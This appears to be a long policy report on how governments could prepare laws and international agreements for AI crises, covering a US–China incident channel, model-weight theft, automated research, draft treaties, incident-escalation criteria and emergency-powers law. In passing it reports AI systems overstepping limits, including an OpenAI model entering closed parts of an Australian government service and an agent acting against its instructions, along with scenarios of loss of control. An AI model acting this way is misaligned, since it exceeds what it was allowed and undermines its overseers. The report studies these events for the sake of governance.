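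Safety advocates could draft conditions to attach to a rescue, even if they oppose it. Under the 2020 relief law, airlines that accepted payroll grants could not lay off staff until the end of September. A similar clause could require any AI developer that takes public money to let government testers examine its models before release, report serious incidents, and keep paying the staff who secure its model weights.

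## What would fit an international crisis over AI?

A government can rescue a bank or extend unemployment benefits on its own. But if an AI system sends soldiers after the wrong ship, or foreign spies copy a leading model, the remedy depends partly on a rival government, which may have caused the problem. The United States and China matter most because their companies build nearly all of the most capable models. In September 2026 they agreed to warn each other about AI incidents but did not publicly define "incident".

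### The US–China incident channel

China and the United States agreed in May 2026 to start talks between their governments on AI, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. At first, only Beijing announced the agreement as a formal result of the summit. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* interprets this as an early sign that Washington was less ready for the talks.

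After a second summit in late September, both governments confirmed the dialogue and added a channel for AI incidents. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that China also promised in its statement a memorandum on preventing crises between the two militaries. The White House calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue because President Trump dislikes the term AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

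In November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the channel would let either side warn the other promptly of a serious incident, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said who would staff it, what they would report or what should happen after an alert. 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, said in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the next talks should define a serious loss of control, decide which incidents each side must report and how fast, and set the consequences of failing to report. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described those talks as scheduled for that month.

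Such talks can fail for reasons as simple as mismatched delegations. When American and Chinese officials met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

### A military accident or false alarm

In spring 2026, during the conflict with Iran, American intelligence analysts used an AI chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN reported the incident on 18 September, citing four sources, according to 王智远's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026). The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said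 it was not aware of the matter. 王智远 notes that senior officials from the two countries met two days after the story appeared and that the incident channel followed within a week, but neither government has linked these events.

If the boarding had gone ahead and sailors had died, the two governments could have agreed within days that their leaders would speak, that the United States would say it intended no attack on China, and that both would keep their forces apart. The Americans could also have stopped using the chatbot for such reports. None of these steps would have required a treaty or an explanation of what went wrong in the software.

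Rules of conduct would take months to negotiate. The American and Soviet navies negotiated their 1972 agreement on incidents at sea in about seven months, after years of dangerous encounters. A similar agreement on AI could require a person to check the underlying evidence before forces act on an AI system's report, and require each side to preserve the system's records after an accident. It could build on a 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

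A ban on military AI is much less likely. A right to inspect a rival's targeting software is also much less likely, because an inspector who learned how the software worked would also learn how to fool it.

Even a simple hotline works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The planned military memorandum could, at very little cost, name duty officers on each side and set a deadline for them to respond.

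### The theft of a leading model

A stolen model is harder to negotiate over than a damaged ship. The thief can return the weights and still keep copies, and no inspector could prove that every copy was gone. The victim may not notice the theft for months, and may then prefer to keep quiet because an accusation would reveal to the thief which of the thief's methods had been detected.

Within days, the two governments could probably agree on very little, since the accused government would deny everything. The victim could warn it privately not to use the model against hospitals or power grids. Both would want to keep the model away from criminals, so they might promise to tell each other if it leaked further.

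A promise not to do it again is possible within months, and there is a precedent. In September 2015, under threat of American sanctions, Xi agreed with President Barack Obama that neither government would steal trade secrets online for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. The agreement also didn't cover spying for national security, which neither side is likely to give up, and any government would put stealing a frontier model in that category.

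The better ready-made proposals are therefore domestic. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 ways an attacker could obtain a model's weights and describes five levels of protection, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. A law could require a developer to reach a given level before training a model with certain abilities. Legislators would need to start early, because RAND thought developers could not reach the top level soon or without government help.

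A milder dispute over copying has not ended the talks. According to 王智远, on 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. China responded and still took part in the dialogue that month. But distillation only approximates a model, and the theft of a complete one might provoke a stronger reaction.

### Pacing the Frontier

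The third kind of crisis would begin inside a company, where AI systems could do so much of the work of designing their successors that each generation arrived before people could finish testing the last. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models were already writing most of the code added to the company's codebase, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

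On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of several AI companies published a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the employees did not ask for a stop or a pause.

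A copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and people from smaller laboratories such as Thinking Machines, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials.

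The signatories turned to the US government because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the people he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. The statement contained no commitments, and Nolan called its language careful and slightly vague. David Krueger, founder of the non-profit Evitable, was blunter. He said it would be "insane" to hand AI research over to a system that was not clearly aligned, meaning one whose aims might differ from those its developers intended.

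A September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves immediately and to let outsiders verify it. But competitors who agree to slow down together might face an antitrust case, which is a practical reason to involve the government. Also in September, Amodei called on developers to slow down until safety work and oversight could catch up. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help with the details, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

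### What did governments answer?

France held the presidency of the United Nations Security Council in September and called a briefing on frontier AI for the 23rd. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it was the council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Amodei told the council badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole".

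Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises the speakers' requests, which were fairly specific. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Altman asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, and for secure channels to warn of new threats. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

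According to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that fast progress was no reason to pause. He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls, and China called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security. The US–China incident channel, announced a few days later, comes closest to an official answer to the July statement, but it deals with warnings and does not slow research.

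If automated research did get out of control, either government could admit it through that channel within days and ask its own companies to stop particular experiments. Within months, the two could agree on a common measure of how much research AI systems do and try out ways of counting chips. They might even set a temporary cap on the largest training runs, with each country enforcing it on its own companies. A permanent halt seems unachievable, as does giving foreign inspectors free access to a developer's code.

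### Treaties drafted in advance

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments prepare "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks made of separate modules, so that after a crisis they can sign only the parts that fit. The frameworks would include red lines, agreed beforehand, on what nobody may do with AI. Governments would also set up back-channels between officials and between technical experts, modelled on the "red phones" of the Cold War. National AI security institutes would get money and a formal role in emergencies, with triggers defined in advance, and developers would share more of what they know about failures. These parts support one another, since a red line is of little use if no institute has the authority to say that someone has crossed it.

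The most promising module would copy the 1986 nuclear conventions on early notice and assistance, which also require each country to keep a 24-hour contact point. An AI version could require a government to tell another country as soon as it learns that an AI agent has broken into computers there. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service that were closed to the public, but Australia's prime minister did not disclose this until 23 September. The assistance duty could require the developer's government to supply logs and staff to help find anything the agent left behind.

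The nuclear conventions leave the reporting of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary. An AI treaty would probably have a similar gap, because military powers would want the same exemption for AI.

The most ambitious draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. In a 2025 research agenda, its researchers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher described four possible futures. In the first, governments mostly leave companies alone. In the second, the United States runs a national project to get far ahead of everyone else. In the third, rival states hold each other back by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. In the fourth, which Barnett and Scher prefer, countries build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous AI development,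 and then use it to halt that development together. The July statement called for something like the off switch but not for the halt.

MIRI published a full draft agreement that November. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations and monitor those above 10^22. The ban would start at about a twentieth of the computing operations OpenAI is estimated to have used for GPT-4 in 2023. Anyone who owned chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to register them and keep them where inspectors could monitor them. The agreement would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the rules harder to verify, but people could keep using existing models.

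The draft has definitions and numerical triggers, so negotiators could start from it. But its limits are far below the models that companies now sell, and its drafters acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. A catastrophe might create that will. After a smaller shock, governments would more likely borrow the draft's inspection rules and set much higher limits.

### Which incidents should set off an alarm?

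A duty to notify needs a test that an official on call can apply. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes one and tries it on ten incidents. The official works through eight criteria in order. Under the first two, the official checks whether AI helped cause the incident and whether the incident falls outside the scheme, as military incidents do under many laws. Under the third, the official escalates the incident directly to the highest level, even if nobody has been hurt, when a model has helped with a weapon of mass destruction, someone has stolen its weights, or its developer has lost control of it.

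The other criteria let officials group small incidents with a common cause. They also cover the severity of the harm, its spread across borders, whether it can be undone, and whether a near miss revealed a wider weakness. Officials then classify each incident as "escalate", which calls for international coordination, "alert", which calls for sharing information or support, or "discard".

The researchers rated five of the ten incidents "escalate", including a state-sponsored cyber-espionage campaign and a mass of sexual deepfakes. They rated two "alert" and three "discard". The deepfakes qualified as "escalate" only because the researchers assessed them together, since a single image would not have scored high enough. At the peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 such images an hour.

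The discarded incidents are more troubling. One involved military AI targeting, which the scheme excludes at the second step, so the scheme would not help with a false alarm at sea. Another was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. An agent that acted against its instructions led only to an "alert", although loss of control is supposed to trigger immediate escalation.

Gomez and colleagues found worse gaps in existing law. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it causes harm such as death or injury, and the EU's AI Act also mostly requires harm to have occurred. A developer can detect the theft but usually cannot tell what the thief does with the weights. The World Health Organization avoids this problem by requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox immediately.

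The study is small, and the researchers chose the incidents and applied their own criteria, so it is better evidence of where reporting rules fail than of how well these eight would work in an emergency. The American and Chinese negotiators could still use the three immediate triggers as a first draft, though a government that had stolen a model would be very unlikely to report the theft.

### What would verification require?

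Governments can count missile silos by satellite and detect nuclear tests with seismometers. They have no comparable method for AI, because from the outside a data centre used to train a new model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions.

Inspectors would first have to know where the chips are. Very few factories can make the most advanced ones, so officials could register each chip as it left the factory and track it to a data centre. Chips already sold would be harder to find, because MIRI's limit of 16 H100s is two ordinary servers, which would fit in a cupboard.

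They would then have to find out what the chips were doing. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed that chips should occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the weights they were working on. The developer would later hand over a record of the training run. Inspectors would rerun short stretches of the training on machines they trusted and check that the fingerprints matched. Chips do not do this today, so engineers would have to build the feature and convince both sides that nobody had tampered with it.

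According to Wilkinson and colleagues, China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. The United States has little reason to restrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. Repeating the calculations inside a sealed building that both countries guard might partly meet China's objection, since no inspector would take the weights away.

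Counting chips also works better for one huge training run than for automated research, which may consist of thousands of small experiments. As methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach a given ability, so any fixed limit on computing power restricts them less each year. An agreement on research would therefore have to rely partly on interviews, protected whistleblowers and ordinary spying.

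### Do the conditions for an agreement hold?

The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and international coordination, looked at which past shocks led to international agreements. It found five conditions that helped: an existing institution, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments whose interests roughly coincide, and a solution ready to use.

Three Mile Island met few of the five conditions. The 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant released little radiation and hurt nobody abroad, so no treaty followed. But the American industry set up its own inspection body, which became the model for a worldwide body after Chernobyl. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, met nearly all five. The UN's environment agency had already done preparatory work, and the manufacturer DuPont had found substitutes it could sell. COVID-19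 did harm everywhere but had no agreed cause, and governments needed more than three years to agree on a pandemic treaty, which has no direct enforcement and does not include the United States.

The Option Space calls its findings a rough map, and the cases are famous ones chosen by hand. Applied to AI at the end of 2026, the five conditions give a mixed result:

| Condition | Military accident | Theft of a model | Runaway AI research |
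|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | Partial | Weak | Weak |
| Clear cause | Partial | Weak | Partial |
| Harm across borders | Strong | Partial | Weak at first |
| Shared interests | Strong | Weak | Partial |
| Ready solution | Strong | Partial | Partial |

Of the three crises, a military accident offers the best chance of agreement, because neither government wants a war by mistake and naval officers have used suitable rules for half a century. The biggest obstacle in all three cases is that AI has no institution like the IAEA, which in 1986 already had Soviet and Western members, its own experts, and lawyers who could draft a treaty. The UN set up a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI in 2025, but neither has the authority to carry out inspections. No AI developer is yet in a position to play the role DuPont played in the ozone case, because none sells a profitable substitute for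 faster progress.

### Could a crisis make the rivalry worse?

A shock could also push the two countries further apart. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, Americans responded by spending far more on missiles, space and science. Proof that one country's AI research had suddenly accelerated might have the same effect on the other. Wilkinson and colleagues describe superintelligence as a prize both governments want and a race both think they must not lose. Theft would give the victim a reason to keep its models secret, which would make them harder for anyone to oversee.

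Warnings can also do harm. Christopher LaRoche, whose article EconoTimes cites, argues that one of the two countries could mistake a technical failure for an attack because they have no shared criteria for incidents. A government alerted to an escaped AI agent might suspect that the alert was a cover story for an attack.

Relations between the United States and China were friendly but fragile in late 2026. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on good personal terms but still at odds over AI chips (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. The American trade representative has kept chip export controls off the agenda of the talks, which makes it easier to discuss accidents but leaves the main dispute unresolved.

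The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought the world close to nuclear war, and within a year Washington and Moscow had agreed to a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. They still went on building weapons for another two decades. This history is somewhat reassuring, because an agreement to answer a hotline or report an escaped AI agent can likewise be worth signing for two governments that intend to keep competing.

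## Can a workable law be written before the crisis?

Legislators can write most of a crisis law in advance. They can decide who may issue an order, which orders that person may give, how a company can appeal, what it must report, who pays and when the power ends. None of these choices depends on which model fails or why. But drafters can't know what will cause the crisis, what the technology will look like when it happens, or whether a majority will vote for their text.

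The AI Kill Switch Act contains both kinds of provision. Its appeal procedure would work for almost any incident, but its definition of a loss of control already fit the Hugging Face breach poorly.

### A model law for epidemics

On 4 October 2001, doctors diagnosed inhaled anthrax in a man in Florida, the first case in a series of attacks by post that killed five people. Within days, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked a law centre run by Georgetown and Johns Hopkins universities to write a model law on health emergencies that each state could adapt. The centre published a first draft on 23 October and a second on 21 December. *The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act* (Gostin, 2002) gives the lead drafter's account.

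Much of the work behind the nineteen-day draft already existed. Aryanpur reported in *Law Professor Drafts Legislation with CDC* that Gostin had been working on such a law with an advisory committee for several years. Specialists had met that April to discuss states' emergency health powers, and two exercises simulating smallpox and plague attacks had exposed weaknesses in the public health system. The drafters also borrowed heavily from existing state laws, so that legislators would recognise the language and critics would find it harder to call the powers radical.

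The December text, *The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act* (Center for Law and the Public's Health, 2001), sets two conditions for declaring an emergency. Officials must believe that bioterrorism, or a new or previously controlled infectious agent or toxin, has caused an illness or is about to. The illness must also be highly likely to cause many deaths, many serious disabilities, or widespread exposure that could harm many people later. The governor may then declare an emergency, which allows health officials to close buildings, ration medical supplies and order quarantines, subject to court review. The emergency ends after 30 days unless the governor renews it, and the legislature can end it at any time by majority vote.

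The drafters were thinking of anthrax, but their trigger would also have covered COVID-19 eighteen years later, because it describes a kind of danger without naming a specific germ. An AI law could similarly be triggered when a system gains access to outside computers without permission, whatever the system's design.

By October 2002, 36 states and the District of Columbia had introduced bills based on the model. Gostin writes that 20 states and the District passed one, but elsewhere the same article includes in that figure places that were only expected to pass one soon. Few states wanted the whole model. In December 2001, legislators from nearly a dozen states went through the text line by line and declared it "bad" legislation, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Lawmakers not keen on model public health law* (2001). The drafters had worked with national associations of governors and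 legislators but apparently had not consulted the state lawmakers who would vote on it. A Kansas senator thought it would be easier to win support for a checklist than for a bill. A Hawaii senator had already used the model as a checklist to draft two bills, one of which updated a quarantine law from 1869.

A libertarian doctors' association said the model act "turns governors into dictators", and law teachers in Boston compared it to the Soviet approach to public health. The Heritage Foundation's *The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act* called the act an assault on civil liberties and noted that one of its drafters had been closely involved in Hillary Clinton's health care task force.

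Between October and December the drafters made several concessions. The first draft let a legislature end an emergency only after 60 days and by a two-thirds majority, while the second let a simple majority end it immediately. The drafters also removed criminal penalties for people who refused vaccination, treatment or isolation, and made clear that the act did not apply to HIV or ordinary influenza. Gostin says the centre had always planned to revise the text after public comment, and blames misinformation for much of the remaining criticism. But the critics had evidently found real faults while legislators still had time to fix them.

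After COVID-19 tested these laws, 15 states passed legislation to cut their governors' emergency powers, according to Schwab (2026) in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*. They include four of the 20 states that Gostin lists as having used the model act (Florida, New Hampshire, Tennessee and Utah), compared with 11 of the other 30. The difference is encouraging for people who want to write laws in advance, but party politics may explain it, and states adopted very different parts of the model.

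New York never passed its version of the health powers act. During the pandemic its legislature gave the governor broad new powers, and it later became one of the 15 states that cut such powers back. *Protecting the Public's Health in Pandemics* suggests that a health powers act might have made the rushed grant of power unnecessary.

### Preparing for more than one scenario

According to the model act's preamble, a law is not enough, because states also need trained health workers, efficient data systems and laboratories. A government preparing for AI crises has to decide which staff, data systems and facilities to build up without knowing which crisis will come.

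An influenza pandemic was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations did not allow for a virus that people could spread without having symptoms, as they did with COVID-19. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, use this example to argue against ranking risks by likelihood and preparing for the top one. They propose looking at many different crises and working out what a government would need to be able to do in each, as armed forces and disaster agencies have long done.

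The researchers first collected scenarios for four types of crisis: loss of control, a dangerous concentration of power, AI-aided biological attacks, and AI-aided cyberattacks. For each type, they picked three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the outcome or whether the AI acted without human approval. They then looked for a scenario to match each of the eight possible combinations. This gave them 28 scenarios, chosen for variety rather than likelihood.

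They then listed 65 capabilities, each consisting of an action and something to apply it to, such as containing a model that is already in use. For every capability in every scenario, a rater answers three questions:

- Would it meet a need in this crisis?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

The rater also uses three-point scales to score how much the capability would help and how much it would harm others. A government can then rank the capabilities by whatever rule it prefers. A cautious government might count the scenarios in which a capability helps without serious side effects. Another might count only the scenarios in which the capability changes the outcome.

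So far the team has rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising the responsible institutions and acting jointly with other countries came at or near the top under most ranking rules. The ranking changed when the team counted only decisive effects. Mobilising institutions was decisive in 4 per cent of scenarios, and containing a model in use in 32 per cent. So coordination seems useful in almost every crisis, but it is rarely enough to end one.

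The raters thought a government could improvise only one of the 13 capabilities in time. In some loss-of-control scenarios, the response depended on 12 of them, so a government that had built 11 might still fail. Biological attacks and cyberattacks looked somewhat easier to handle because health and security agencies could already do part of the work.

These numbers are weak evidence because the researchers rated their own list, and they describe the results as illustrative. Their method also does not specify when a government should use a capability, so someone still has to write that trigger. Their two immediate recommendations do not depend on the numbers. A government should name a lead institution for each type of crisis and check which working relationships it already has with AI developers, suppliers and foreign regulators. Both would cost very little.

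Governments and companies have done little of this so far. One explanation, which Mengesha gives in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, is that everyone benefits from readiness, but whoever provides it has to slow down or pay for staff to stand by. Mengesha proposes a register, run by a public authority, in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would file their plans in advance. Each plan would state what event would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it would use. The authority would look for gaps and contradictions, and an organisation that failed to act when its trigger occurred could lose a deposit.

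Companies would probably resist such a register, as Mengesha acknowledges, because a precise plan limits their freedom later.

### Building capacity before the danger is clear

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock make a more general case for preparing early. They want governments to be ready to regulate competently if it becomes necessary, rather than leave AI to the market or impose strict rules while its risks are still uncertain. The preparations they propose include powers to collect information, protection for whistleblowers, secure channels for sharing information with allies, testing of models before release, and standards for protecting model weights. They would also let agencies update legal definitions without a new statute.

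Their main reason is that institutions take a long time to build. A government that starts hiring only once the danger is obvious may have nobody who understands the models when it needs to decide. They expect these measures to cost taxpayers money but to burden companies very little. This is plausible for hiring experts and protecting whistleblowers, but less so for compulsory testing, which is also on their list and could delay a product.

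Winter and Bullock also argue that, if AI may change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, almost anything that improves the odds even slightly is worth the money. This argument does not help a budget official choose among ten proposals, but the ratings that Mengesha and colleagues propose could, once enough experts have supplied them.

### How ready are the existing proposals?

The table gives one proposal for each type of crisis. "Standing duty" means the rule would always apply, so it needs no emergency trigger or expiry date.

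| Crisis and proposal | Text | Responsible body | Staff and money | Checkable trigger | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control: AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | CISA | No | Partly | No |
| Cyberattack: "significant incident" power of 2021 | In force | CISA | Too little | Partly | Yes |
| Biological attack: Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | Bill | Commerce Department | Not secured | Standing duty | Standing duty |
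| Market crash: failure plans for AI providers | No | None chosen | No | Yes, number of critical customers | Standing duty |
| Job losses: longer unemployment benefits | 1970 law, needs amending | Labor Department and states | Partly | Yes, but it can miss young workers | Ends when unemployment falls |
| International incident: US–China channel | Terms not public | Not named | Not announced | No | None announced |

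Wording is a large part of the problem with the proposals for a market crash and an international incident. The other four proposals have a bill or an existing law to work from, and their most serious weakness is usually a shortage of people and money.

CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, is responsible for two of the six. In the same week, it might have to judge whether a model had escaped and help hundreds of hospitals with ransomware. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that the agency had lost about a third of its staff. The last scheduled payment into its small incident fund was for the fiscal year that ended in September. Even perfect definitions in the U.S. House text of the Kill Switch Act would not give CISA more inspectors.

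In Congress, one law usually authorises spending and another supplies the funds, so a bill that mentions money may not provide it. A House bill reproduced on the website Bill Sponsor would write the Commerce Department's AI testing centre into law, but only "subject to the availability of appropriations". Anyone preparing an emergency bill should therefore draft the provision that supplies the funds at the same time. An AI bill could also imitate the model health act's section on transferring funds during an emergency and repaying them afterwards.

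A lack of capacity can change the law itself, as it did with unemployment benefits in 2020. Some members of Congress wanted to replace each worker's lost wages, but many states' computer systems were too old to calculate individual amounts quickly. Congress instead added a flat $600 a week to everyone's benefits, which gave many low-paid workers more than they had earned in their jobs. Solving that problem in March 2020 required better computers rather than more careful drafting.

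China has done more to write down the practical steps. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a national standards committee released a draft guide to emergencies involving generative AI services in December 2024 and issued the final version in September 2025. Response teams can use the guide to rehearse, though having it doesn't prove they can carry it out.

### Objections to preparing for a crisis

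Planners will guess some things wrong. The US Treasury did in 2008, but its April memo also listed the option the government eventually chose, so the preparation was still useful after its main idea failed. A plan for AI should likewise give officials several possible orders to choose from, and put more effort into contacts and staff than into predicting one sequence of events.

Plans also go out of date. Mengesha and colleagues describe 15 US planning scenarios from the mid-2000s, 12 of them about terrorism, that kept shaping a list of national capabilities long after the threats had changed. A threshold based on the cost of computing power could go out of date even faster. The Kill Switch Act addresses this by requiring CISA to revise its main definitions every year. But an agency that can update a definition can also use it to extend its own power, so Congress should set outer limits in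 the statute.

The fear that officials will abuse an emergency power is well founded, and an expiry date may offer little protection. Under the 2001 model act, the governor could keep renewing an emergency every 30 days unless the legislature stepped in. After COVID-19, the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, wrote a new model act on health emergencies. Diller (2024), in *Governors Slightly More Bound?*, called the new act a disappointment because governors could still rule indefinitely.

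Schwab worries about the opposite mistake. The Kentucky governor's emergency powers now end after 30 days unless the legislature extends them, and the legislature sits only part of the year. If tornadoes struck while it was away, the recovery could stall. Schwab would rather the law convene the legislature automatically when an emergency is declared, require fuller reports from the governor, and let lawmakers change one order without cancelling the whole response. Schwab was once the chief lawyer for Pennsylvania's executive branch, which lost more power than most, but the suggestions are sensible. A law could similarly require a congressional hearing within a fixed number of days after the government orders an AI model shut down.

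Industry also has drafts, and far more money to promote them. Anthropic's bill was circulating on Capitol Hill before the public knew about it. gabsherm adds that AI companies have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on politics, while the government has shut down or neglected several bodies that might have offered independent advice. Other groups have reason to prepare their own drafts, because otherwise a company's may be the only one available. Publishing drafts early would also help, because outsiders can notice a suspiciously high threshold if they have a month to read the bill, but probably not if they first see it the night before a vote.

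Some people object that planning for a crisis gives everyone an excuse to wait for one. They are right about any measure that could pass now. Congress could require DNA screening without an epidemic and hire testers without another escaped model, and a useful warning may never come. Preparation makes most sense for measures that have no majority yet, such as a compulsory shutdown power, though their sponsors should still keep trying to pass them before a crisis.

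Advocates can also lose the public's trust by exploiting a disaster. The Heritage Foundation accused the model act's supporters of having "a hidden agenda", and that charge is easier to believe when advocates suddenly present an old proposal as the answer to a new tragedy. The best protection is to publish the proposal beforehand and be open about its age. Advocates should then ask only for the parts that fit what happened. For instance, a group that wants to limit open-weight models should not cite an attack carried out with a closed model to argue for those limits.

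### Practical advice, and what happened in July

gabsherm advises researchers and advocacy groups to spend years getting to know congressional staff, because members of Congress tend to turn to trusted people close to them before they ask outside experts. Proposals should be short enough to start a negotiation and sound enough to survive scrutiny, and the relevant officials should have seen them already. Groups should also circulate a clear description of the problem. Otherwise, in the first days of a crisis, companies or journalists may define it for them.

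A group also needs its own plan for those days. Some people in AI policy recommend choosing the one to three crises that seem most likely and listing tasks for each, with a review twice a year. The group can then prepare for those tasks in advance. If one is to brief a committee's staff, for example, somebody should meet them this year. The plan should also cover false alarms, since a group that declares an emergency too early may damage the credibility of everyone working on the subject.

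The response to the Hugging Face breach offers some evidence that preparation works. The Kill Switch Act's sponsors introduced their bill within days of OpenAI's disclosure, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Their press release already included statements of support from five advocacy groups, listed in PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. A few people also reported informally that plans like those described above had helped them respond that month. But they gave no details, and the bill has not passed.

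The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which published its advice nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public, had much more success. According to gabsherm, the government carried out about 80 per cent of its recommendations over the following five years. Congress had created the commission, and four commissioners were sitting legislators who could introduce its proposals as bills.
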